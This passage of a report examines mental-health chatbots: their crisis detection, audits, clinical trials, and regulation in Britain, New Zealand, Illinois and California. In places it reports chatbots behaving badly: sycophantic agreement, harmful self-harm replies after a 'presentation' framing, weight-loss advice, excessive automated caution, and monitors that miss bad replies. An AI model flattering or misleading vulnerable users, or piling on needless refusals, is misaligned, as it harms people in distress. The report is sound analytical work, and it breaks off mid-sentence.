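The second layer is a detector that reads only the user's messages. Its first stage turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts, regardless of what the chatbot says, and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

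Two layers of crisis detection help most when they miss different messages. If each missed 10% of people at risk, both would miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they failed on the same messages. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the detector missed it, but the model recognised the meaning and gave crisis contacts.

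### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

For the study, published in January 2026, the researchers randomly sampled conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If it flagged one that Ash's own detector had not flagged, psychologists read it to determine whether the risk was real and whether Ash had offered crisis contacts.

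| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags from the auditor | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by Ash's detector | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to read | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk without crisis contacts | 3 | 0 |

The detector therefore missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, but the chatbot, Ash, gave crisis contacts in 77 of them. In the other three, which all concerned self-injury, it did not. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without giving any contacts, and the user later left grateful feedback.

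The paper reports that Ash missed three cases among the 800 flagged conversations, a rate of 0.38%. Many of those 800 contained no risk, so the rate understates how often Ash failed someone who needed help. A second check allows a better estimate. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found a risk in six (1%). That suggests about 200 risky conversations in the full 20,000. Three misses out of 200 would be 1.5%, which is still low.

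Ash gave crisis contacts in all six cases, but six cases are too few to establish much. A system that handled 54% of risky conversations correctly would get six out of six about one time in 40. The paper also calculates that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed risk, but this offers limited reassurance because only about 1% contain any risk at all. The audit counted giving crisis contacts as a success and didn't check whether anyone used them.

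Real users often expressed risk indirectly or in private language, unlike the blunt requests in many simulated tests. When Stamatis and colleagues ran four published tests, two were so easy that Ash and its general-purpose rivals all scored close to 100%. On the 30 questions from the RAND research, Ash's model gave almost no direct responses at the two highest risk levels. But it directly answered only 5% of very-low-risk questions, and only a quarter of requests for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A test that rewarded the model for not answering directly would still score it highly. On a fourth set of prompts, Ash gave harmful replies about suicide and self-harm 0.4% of the time, rising to 10% when the user added that the request was for a presentation. These tests used the model alone, without the detector.

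### Why most alarms can be false

In the random sample of 600, the auditor caught all six risky conversations and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a false-alarm rate of 0.84%. Five of its 11 alarms were therefore false. As with the filter in the earlier example, the share of false alarms grows as the danger gets rarer. If only ten of 10,000 conversations involved real danger, an equally accurate auditor would flag those ten and wrongly flag 84 others, so 89% of its alarms would be false. Roughly speaking, most alarms are false once the danger is rarer than the detector's false-alarm rate.

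The harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. An unnecessary banner is a small annoyance, so Ash can use a sensitive detector, but an unnecessary phone call takes a clinician's time and may alarm the user. False alarms also took up reviewers' time in the audit. In September, psychologists read every conversation that the auditor had flagged at least once but Ash's detector had not, and 231 of the 276 (84%) contained no risk. The psychologists could not keep up, so for December the researchers required three flags in four readings before psychologists reviewed a conversation. This stricter rule probably excluded few cases that Ash's detector had missed, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a missed case.

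### Clinicians who call within minutes

The last step in Ash's safeguards is to show crisis contacts on the screen. In October 2026, Glasner, Michero and Stewart reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* on a system in which a person follows up. They are affiliated with Digital Therapeutics, Inc., a New York company, and the University of California, Los Angeles. They studied two groups of American adults who used Sona, a wellness chatbot.

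Most alerts came from a depression questionnaire rather than from conversations. Anyone who reported having thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead in the previous two weeks triggered an alert. For the second group, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and could raise an alert. After an alert, counsellors telephoned the person to assess the danger.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
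|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650, with at least mild symptoms |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 (234 from the questionnaire, 50 from conversations) |
| People with an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Average time to first attempted contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes (for the 91 alerts with a usable time) |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Staffing | 8 am to 7.30 pm, five days a week | 24 hours a day, five days a week |

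The counsellors were quick, but more than half of the people they tried to reach never responded. Text messages, added in July, accounted for 28 of that group's 98 successful contacts, while email rarely worked. Across both groups, 75 people completed a standard suicide-risk interview, and one was having suicidal thoughts at the time.

That person had triggered an alert at the start of the study but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later they triggered another, replied by text and described concrete plans. The counsellor asked the county crisis service to check on them, and police contacted them in person. The person denied any intent and did not go to hospital. A chatbot that only displayed a hotline number could not have arranged that visit, but arranging it took two alerts and 30 days.

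In an outside set of written dialogues, the language model flagged all 58 that involved current suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 with no warning signs. This comparison left out the ambiguous dialogues, and the researchers could not measure how many disclosures the model missed among Sona's users. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented harm. Most of the people reached were already receiving mental-health care, and people with no other help might respond differently. Several of the seven participants interviewed welcomed the call, but some were surprised by it even though the app had warned them.

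Staffing is the main obstacle to using this system more widely. Eight of the 50 conversational alerts came at weekends, outside staffed hours. At July's rate, a product with 50,000 similar users would produce about 3,800 conversational alerts a month, which a well-funded company could probably handle. But OpenAI would need 15,000 clinicians working full time to call the 1.2 million people a week whose ChatGPT conversations may indicate suicidal planning or intent, if each case took half an hour.

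### Do users get better?

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who got either Therabot or a place on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users, anxiety by 31% and eating-disorder concerns by 19%. These percentages measure change among users only, so they include improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

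Three larger or more demanding trials appeared in April 2026. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared an AI platform with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists the paper among its research. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues compared the purpose-built ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no chatbot. They work at Czech and Dutch universities but recruited some participants through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez tested Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI agent with a mood diary and exercises. They work at the University of Texas and declare no conflicts of interest.

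The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Product | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waiting list | Depression down 51% among users | 8 weeks after the start |
| Israeli AI platform | 995 distressed students | Group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety about 2.2 points lower than in either group, on a 21-point scale; depression 2.0 points lower than on the waiting list, on a 27-point scale | 3 months after a 12-week programme |
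| ChatMind | 147 adults | ChatGPT; no chatbot | Depression 0.47 SD lower than with no chatbot on one of two scales; no clear difference from ChatGPT | End of the 3-week programme |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 distressed Mexican women | Access six months later | Mental health 0.29 SD better | 6 months after the start |

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list makes the chatbot look more effective than it is, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. They may feel let down, or delay seeking other help because they expect treatment. Chatbot users get attention, regular prompts and a reason to expect improvement, and then rate their own symptoms. Suppose depression scores fall by one point on a waiting list, four with a daily mood diary and five with a chatbot. The chatbot beats the waiting list by four points but the diary by only one. The UK advice trial, whose control group also talked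 to a chatbot, found no lasting gain in well-being.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a weaker design because it had no comparison group at all. The study followed 299 Ash users with at least moderate symptoms and found that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks. Many would have improved anyway, since people often look for help when they feel worst. Even so, the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding. Slingshot employees are among the paper's authors.

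In the Israeli trial, group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did. The platform's advantage on anxiety was 2.17 points over one and 2.15 over the other. Because group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety, this result is little evidence of how the platform compares with good therapy. In a trial with the same three kinds of group, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, the advantage on anxiety lasted until follow-up. Shoshani's team considers AI best suited to early help or to supplementing other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

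In the ChatMind trial, ChatGPT reduced depression by 0.44 SD, almost as much as the purpose-built chatbot did, and more of its users completed all nine sessions (62% against 39%). The trial had only about 50 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if larger trials find similar results, anyone selling a purpose-built chatbot will have to justify it on safety grounds.

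Mindsurf provides the best evidence of a lasting benefit. Fewer than 10% of users were still active after six months, yet the improvement persisted, perhaps because users had kept up habits they learned early on. Users were also 35% more likely than the control group to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, which is evidence against the fear that such apps displace human care. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI agent and how much from the diary and exercises.

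In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) compared Limbic Care with a standard PDF workbook given to the control group. Several of the authors work for Limbic, which makes the app, and the title refers to engagement, which is not the same as recovery. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested Wysa among 76 patients waiting for therapy in London and found almost identical changes in depression with and without it. Thirty patients dropped out, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit.

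Reviews that combine many trials find a modest benefit for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports a benefit of 0.40 SD and no effect on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports 0.46 SD, but with a margin of error that includes zero. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, the benefit was no smaller against active comparisons (0.60 SD) than against passive ones such as waiting lists (0.49 SD). This is some evidence that waiting-list comparisons exaggerate the benefit less than critics suppose, although the two sets of trials also differed in their products and participants. Scripted chatbots did about as well as those using AI.

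### Uneven protection in research products

Clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's replies in the Therabot trial and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Its results therefore provide little evidence about an unsupervised app that anyone can download. According to Dartmouth, the researchers themselves warned that generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis without clinical oversight.

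Olisaeloka and colleagues at the University of British Columbia reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built generative chatbots from 11 countries. Some of the chatbots had elaborate safeguards. When Clare R detected danger, it blocked further use of the app and sent the user to crisis services. Others only told users to seek help in an emergency. HopeBot, which relied on written instructions to a general-purpose model, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance.

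Most of the studies had no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Only two formally tracked harmful events, and none defined what would count as one, so a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. The review's search ended in July 2025 and included few commercial products. Newer systems may do better, but the label "built for mental health" guarantees very little, especially in the United States, where the FDA has authorised no such chatbot.

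### Turning clinicians' judgement into rules

Since clinicians can't supervise every reply, several teams are trying to automate some of the clinicians' work. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the digital-health company Sword Health, built a safety layer that detects danger and gives the chatbot instructions on how to respond, described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. In simulated conversations rated by psychologists, the layer raised the estimated chance of a proper response from 62.9% to 88.5% for an OpenAI model, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for a freely available model. It missed 8% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. If only 1% of real conversations were dangerous, there would be about 16 false alarms for every correct one, though none of the false alarms in the test concerned self-harm.

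A chatbot's mistakes may be harder to detect than a user's distress. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago tested an independent monitor on 100 conversations that clinicians had written. The monitor identified every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts.

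These systems leave the final judgement to a language model, which can make it hard to find out why a reply passed or failed. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, took a different approach at the University of California, Irvine. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules:

1. If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis service.
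2. If distress or its effect on daily life is at least moderate, the reply must refer the user to a licensed professional.
3. The reply must never say how much of a named medicine to take, or how to take it.
4. If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or endorse the behaviour.

The fourth rule addresses a failure that has already happened. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. The incident also inspired an earlier safety system, which Lyu and colleagues cite.

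To apply the rules, a language model answers 15 factual questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, such as whether the user is in distress. A text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains the number 988 or 911. Fixed logic then uses the answers to decide whether to block the reply or add a referral. A separate program has checked every combination of facts for contradictions between the rules. If the system blocks a harmless reply, a developer can see which fact and which rule were responsible. When the same language model applied the rules by itself, it was less consistent. It marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis service when they already named one, although it recognised the service in 54 of those 55 when asked directly.

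The system raised false alarms despite its clear rules, because it can still get the facts wrong. It required crisis contacts in 48% of the cases where clinicians saw no need for them, compared with 28% for the language model alone. Both missed two of the 13 cases that did need them. On 500 prompts chosen to reveal excessive caution, the system blocked 80 replies, added a referral to 364 and left 56 unchanged. The researchers say it is not ready for public use.

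Most of this caution comes from setting the system to assume the worst when a fact is unclear. The clinicians kept that setting after seeing its drawbacks. Ignoring unclear facts would cut blocked replies from 80 to 24, but the researchers don't know whether it would also make the system miss people in crisis.

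## British professional bodies and the commission on AI in healthcare

Clinicians can write rules for a chatbot, as the Irvine team did, but someone has to make companies follow them. In Britain, that would most likely be the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. British professional bodies have been pressing the MHRA and the government to regulate more of the products that people in distress use.

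The British Psychological Society (BPS) set out its position in May 2025, after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, talked about using chatbots to reduce loneliness and treat mental-health problems. The society's president, Roman Raczka, warned of dependence, loss of privacy and an "illusion of connection" (BPS, 2025). He also said that a chatbot can offer an anonymous, non-judgemental space at any hour, which could usefully supplement in-person services. The society mainly asked the government to invest more in mental-health staff.

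The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) went further in February 2026 and called for significant reform of the rules. It criticised the MHRA's consultation on AI for not clearly defining AI, which made it unclear which products the rules would cover. It wanted the regulator to distinguish between tools for clinical care, tools for administration, and tools the public uses outside formal healthcare. It also asked for openness about which tools are regulated, a clear division of liability, training for professionals, and monitoring of products after release.

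### What British therapists report

The BPS followed its statement with a survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports that these practitioners had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. This figure is doubtful, because measuring such a rise would have required each practitioner to count these patients and recall the number from a year earlier. Polls more often ask whether respondents have noticed an increase, so 49% may be the share who said yes, or about 97 people. That share would not measure the size of the rise, since a practitioner who went from one such patient to two would count the same as one who went from one to ten. Unless the BPS confirms Newton's reading, the figure is too uncertain to quote as a growth rate.

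A BACP figure has changed meaning in a similar way. In BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, 38% of therapists who worked with under-18s had clients seeking mental-health guidance from AI. In its February call, BACP said the same 38% had "observed a rise" in children doing so, which is a claim about a trend rather than about how many therapists have such clients.

Seven in ten practitioners in the BPS survey were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental-health support. Larger shares had specific worries, including 88% about the lack of clinical oversight, 87% about inaccurate information and 80% about over-reliance. It would be odd for more people to worry about specific problems than about the practice as a whole, so the society may have put the detailed questions only to those who were already concerned. In that case, the 88% would be about 62%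 of the full sample. With 197 respondents, the survey also has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

In BACP's surveys, 28% of therapists had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from AI tools, and 19% of those working with children reported harmful advice. Their examples included chatbots that encouraged children to diagnose themselves with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or obsessive-compulsive disorder, reinforced their avoidance of things they feared, and validated their feelings whatever they said. As in the American survey described earlier, these percentages are shares of therapists, so they can't show what share of young users were harmed.

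BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* draws on its YouGov survey of 5,058 people aged 16 and over, conducted in February and March 2026. In BACP's summary, almost half of young adults use AI "instead of reaching out to a real ..." about their mental health. This is worrying, but a survey taken at one time can't show how many of them would otherwise have talked to somebody rather than kept the problem to themselves.

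Before 2026, none of the safeguarding concerns Mind received involved AI, but since January nearly 10% have concerned harm linked to using AI for mental-health support. Staff may also have become more alert to AI, so the increase doesn't measure how fast harm is growing.

### Six safeguards from the counsellors

The National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), which represents more than 18,500 therapists, has made the most specific proposals. *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users* (Moss, 2025) lists six principles: AI tools should be time-bound, supportive, adjunctive, transparent, user-autonomous and safeguarded.

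A time-bound tool has an end point, as most courses of therapy do. The Google DeepMind study gives some support for a time limit, since people felt closer to a chatbot and more willing to take its advice after five days of use. But Moss also cites an estimate that only 3% of people who start using a mental-health app are still using it after 30 days, so for most of these apps early abandonment is a more common problem than endless use. Dependence is probably a greater risk with general-purpose chatbots, which people already open every day for work or homework. Those chatbots are also where a limit on the number of sessions would be hardest to apply.

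The NCPS uses "supportive" to mean that a tool should not be directive. This matters because most participants in the UK advice trial said they had followed the chatbot's recommendations. However, someone in immediate danger needs clear direction to call for help. Support also has to allow the chatbot to disagree with the user, or a sycophantic chatbot could satisfy the principle.

An adjunctive tool supplements therapy and doesn't replace it. The American Psychological Association's main rule is also that chatbots should be used this way. Moss reports that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental-health treatment from the National Health Service (NHS). These people have no therapy for a chatbot to supplement, but the rule is sensible guidance for NHS managers tempted to replace counsellors with software.

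Transparency about a tool's limits is unlikely to protect users much by itself, since advice in the Stanford experiments was no less influential when people believed it came from an AI. It may be more useful to the health services that buy these tools. In its later evidence to the national commission, the NCPS asked for disclosure of each tool's therapeutic approach, where it stores data, and whether its maker uses that data for training.

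The last two principles, user autonomy and clear escalation to human help, can conflict. In the Sona study, escalation led to a police visit. Clinicians face the same dilemma, and follow professional rules on when they may break confidentiality. A chatbot company would have to decide in advance when it would override a user's wishes, and tell users what it has decided before they confide anything.

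The society has shared its principles with NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. This may be the quickest way to make the principles binding, because an NHS service can write conditions into a contract with a supplier. No such contract covers someone who uses ChatGPT at home.

### Software with a medical purpose

The MHRA already regulates some digital mental health tools as medical devices, so Moss's further claim that there is "no regulation of AI or digital mental health support tools" goes too far. Under the MHRA's guidance for manufacturers, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a product is a medical device if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality.

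Functionality depends on what the software does with information. Storing a diary entry or showing a fixed chapter counts as low functionality, while personalising output or processing information with AI counts as high. Collecting a user's details is therefore low functionality if the product uses a fixed form, but high if a generative chatbot asks for them in conversation. Every chatbot that runs on a language model meets the condition of high functionality, so its legal status depends on its purpose.

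A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and is aimed at a condition or symptoms that a clinician would consider significant. The MHRA lists "AI therapist" among its examples of treatment. Small changes in a maker's description can change the answer:

| What the maker claims or does | Medical purpose? |
|---|---|
| Helps with poor sleep, but only below clinical levels | No |
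| Helps with poor sleep, including in people with insomnia disorder or depression | Yes |
| Improves sleep and can prevent depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Reduces stress in people with epilepsy | Yes |
| Promises well-being on its website, but suggests on social media that it lowers the risk of depression | Yes, by inference |

The last example shows that a maker can't avoid regulation just by labelling its product "well-being". The MHRA also considers adverts, instructions and whether NHS services recommend the product. If family doctors regularly suggest a well-being app to patients with moderate depression, the maker must either treat it as a medical device or make sure the doctors stop recommending it.

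This reasoning could in principle extend to general-purpose chatbots, because the MHRA says that checking how typical users understand and use a product can help establish its purpose. But the guidance covers products that support mental health and well-being, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can truthfully say that it sells a tool for any task. The regulator would need to interpret its own test very broadly to treat that chatbot as a medical device because many people use it as a therapist.

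Online-safety law doesn't fill the gap either. Moss argues that the Online Safety Act regulates harmful content on platforms and was never meant to cover the safety of therapeutic conduct. For example, a chatbot could agree for weeks with the woman described earlier, who believes her colleagues are sending her coded warnings, without producing a sentence that a content rule would forbid, because the harm comes from the accumulated agreement. BACP similarly complains that AI tools that claim no medical benefit may come under broader laws that don't specifically address mental-health support.

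Several other British bodies and laws are relevant to these products. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* cites a parliamentary briefing that lists health-service regulators, data-protection law and equality law, and finds gaps in who is responsible for safety once a tool enters routine care. The European Union's AI Act instead sets strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI, which may include some mental-health tools for patients, again depending partly on their intended use. A British copy of that law would therefore not necessarily cover a chatbot sold for general use.

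In its evidence to the national commission, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the NCPS asks regulators to consider how people really use and rely on a system, and to treat mental health as a higher-risk area. The case for this is strong, because the present test lets a company influence its own obligations through what it chooses to claim. But it is hard to decide how far the obligations should extend, since people also seek comfort from search engines and online forums, and no company can foresee every use of its product. It could help to impose a duty only once a certain number of people use a chatbot for emotional support. OpenAI's estimates of conversations about suicide show that a large company can at least attempt such a count.

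### Five checks for the public

While these arguments continue, the public has to choose among products that carry very different legal duties. On 27 January 2026 the MHRA published advice for people who use mental-health apps and other digital tools, with online resources for parents, teachers and health workers. It suggests checking:

1. what the product claims to do, and whether it claims to diagnose or treat a condition;
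2. whom it is for, since a tool for adults may not suit a teenager;
3. what evidence shows that it works;
4. what happens to the user's data;
5. whether it is regulated as a medical device, which users can check by looking for a CE or UKCA safety mark and searching the MHRA's public register.

The BPS and BACP both welcomed the advice. It works well for an app that claims to treat anxiety, because a missing safety mark would be a clear warning. It is much less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, which needs no mark because its maker claims no medical benefit. The MHRA adds that an unregulated product is not necessarily unsafe, which is true but leaves users to judge for themselves whether the product is safe.

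The advice also tells people to report harm from a regulated tool through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices. If people report only regulated tools, the MHRA will receive the fewest reports about the unregulated chatbots that many of them use.

### What the national commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who respond to these calls tend to have strong views, so the result does not measure public opinion. The commission also held workshops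 with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and considered human oversight critical.

The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under one of them, a new AI product would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation only after it had performed safely in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A purpose-built chatbot could begin in a few NHS services, with clinicians watching for crises it missed, before a wider release. The Therabot trial tested its chatbot only under supervision.

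The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, because AI can change after approval. This monitoring is essential for chatbots. For example, a safety test run the week before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would have missed the change. The public would be able to search for safety information about particular devices, including adverse incidents.

Monitoring that relies on incident reports will miss some harms. The NCPS told the commission that people may gradually withdraw from others or become less able to tolerate distress, with no single event for anyone to report. It also warned against reading too much into usage figures, because someone who returns every day may be benefiting or becoming dependent, and someone who stops may have recovered or given up on getting help. The society wants services to find out why people leave and whether they have found support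 elsewhere.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes two further recommendations that could matter more for mental health. The first concerns Class I, the lowest-risk category of medical device, in which makers certify their own products and register them with the MHRA. The commission found that many AI products enter the market this way, and that some may need more scrutiny before they do. The second would update the definition of a medical device to clarify which software the rules cover. This could bring in chatbots that people widely use for therapy, or confirm that they fall outside the rules. The commission also proposed fines for manufacturers that break the law.

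BACP welcomed the report's emphasis on transparency, training and human relationships, and said the recommendations reflected many of its own points. It also noted that much of the report is about physical health, and called the recommendations "a starting point" for mental health. The Professional Standards Authority, which accredits the NCPS's register of therapists, supported the report in *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026). It has been bringing together professional regulators and accredited registers to discuss AI.

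The government replied within a month. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), dated 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out first steps for each. MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) adds that the changes will apply across the United Kingdom. Acceptance does not itself change the law. To change the definition of a medical device, ministers would have to amend regulations from 2002.

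*Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (Health Research Authority, 2026) reports that the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing AI medical devices under supervision. This phase will focus on monitoring products after release. A separate MHRA project, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, runs until autumn 2028 and has sponsored a standard for clinical studies of mental-health software. The standard, due in early 2027, will cover the choice of control group, safety measures and length of follow-up, areas in which many of the chatbot trials were weak.

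Mind has set up its own commission on AI and mental health. According to Digital Health's *Mind to tackle AI mental health concerns with new commission*, it will bring together clinicians, technologists, policymakers and people who have had mental-health problems. The commission could address general-purpose chatbots, which are hard to regulate under medical-device law, but as a charity Mind can only recommend changes.

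### New Zealand's rules for psychologists

The New Zealand Psychologists Board registers the country's psychologists and can act against those who fall short of its standards, a power the British associations have only over their own members. It first published guidelines on AI in October 2024 and promised to review them every year. The Board's *Updated Guidelines on Use of AI in Psychology* (2026), issued on 13 March, puts more emphasis on psychologists' accountability for any AI output they use in their services or research. They must review that output for bias and error because, in the Board's view, AI systems have knowledge but not understanding. The update also clarifies how psychologists should give clients an informed choice about the use of AI.

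Under the Board's approach, a psychologist who uses AI to summarise a session can't blame the software if the summary leaves out a client's remark about self-harm. The NCPS, by contrast, told the British commission that clinicians should not be liable if they acted within their role, training and employer's guidance, because they can't see how a system works or detect its hidden biases. It would hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable design faults, and health services responsible for using a tool inappropriately.

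Each position suits a different kind of error. A psychologist who attended a session can check the model's summary against memory and notes, but has no practical way to tell whether the model works less well for some groups of patients. Holding clinicians responsible for every error would also let manufacturers shift responsibility for their own mistakes onto them.

The Board's guidelines apply only to psychologists and the AI they choose to use. If a client asks a chatbot for advice on their own, no psychologist has to review the reply, and the Board has no authority over the company that supplies the chatbot.

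## American law: Illinois's limits on AI therapy and the FDA's position

In August 2025, Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect as soon as it became law. It binds psychologists and, unlike New Zealand's guidelines, the companies that make chatbots. The Act builds on the states' long-standing power to decide who may practise as a therapist.

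### What the Illinois act forbids

Illinois law prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as any service provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is broad and could cover products that promise only better well-being.

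Licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, may still use AI for office work, including scheduling, billing and messages about appointments. They may also use it to keep therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find outside services for a client. They remain fully responsible for the results. Before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session, they must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get explicit consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement does not count as consent.

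In Illinois, licensed professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They may use AI to draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve it.

These limits are in tension with the professional bodies' advice that a chatbot should supplement a clinician's care. The act counts emotional support and reassurance as therapeutic communication, so a psychologist who gave a patient a purpose-built chatbot to use between appointments could be breaking the law. The psychologist might argue that the definition covers only communication in "a clinical or professional setting", which would exclude the patient's home. Software that checked a client's messages for suicidal thoughts might also count as detecting a mental state. The same patient can use ChatGPT every night if no clinician is involved.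 Whether the act covers psychiatrists is unclear, because its list of licensed professionals appears to leave out physicians.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as one violation. For an app that had given therapy to 1,000 people in Illinois, the maximum penalty could be $10,000 if the department treated the whole service as one violation, or $10 million if it counted a violation for each person. The act gives users no express right to sue.

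The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience, and self-help or educational materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. It does not exempt products the FDA has authorised. If the FDA authorised a chatbot to treat depression, its maker still could not offer it as therapy in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducted the treatment or a court ruled that federal device law overrides the Illinois law.

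The department does not appear to have announced any penalties under the act, and no court seems to have ruled on it. The act's scope is therefore still a matter of interpreting its text.

### An AI therapist and a chatbot asked for comfort

A company that advertises an app in Illinois as "your AI therapist for anxiety" breaks the law even if nobody has used the app yet. A disclaimer in small print would not make the advert legal, because the act requires a licensed person to conduct the therapy. Hiring a psychologist to oversee the software would not make it legal either, because psychologists may not hand therapeutic conversations over to AI.

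If a woman quarrels with her husband and asks a general-purpose chatbot to comfort her, the act probably does not apply, even if the replies are identical to the app's. The chatbot's maker never advertised therapy and can argue that it provides a tool for any task, not a service meant to improve mental health. The explicit ban on AI offering reassurance applies only to licensed professionals, and none is involved.

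The department could argue the opposite, because the act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it. A chatbot that guides someone through exercises for panic attacks arguably provides therapy. But a reading that broad might also cover meditation apps, and a court could reject it for that reason. A California lawsuit raises a similar question under that state's law. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT acted unlawfully by advising a man on treatment for his mental-health problems.

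Wellness apps fall between these two examples. Slingshot stopped offering Ash in Illinois and complained that the law had removed its app while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot had a commercial interest in saying this, but the complaint fairly describes how the act treats the two products.

### California's duties for companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and leaves these products on the market. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it probably includes general-purpose chatbots with memory, whatever their makers say they are for. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

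The company that offers the chatbot to the public has three main duties:

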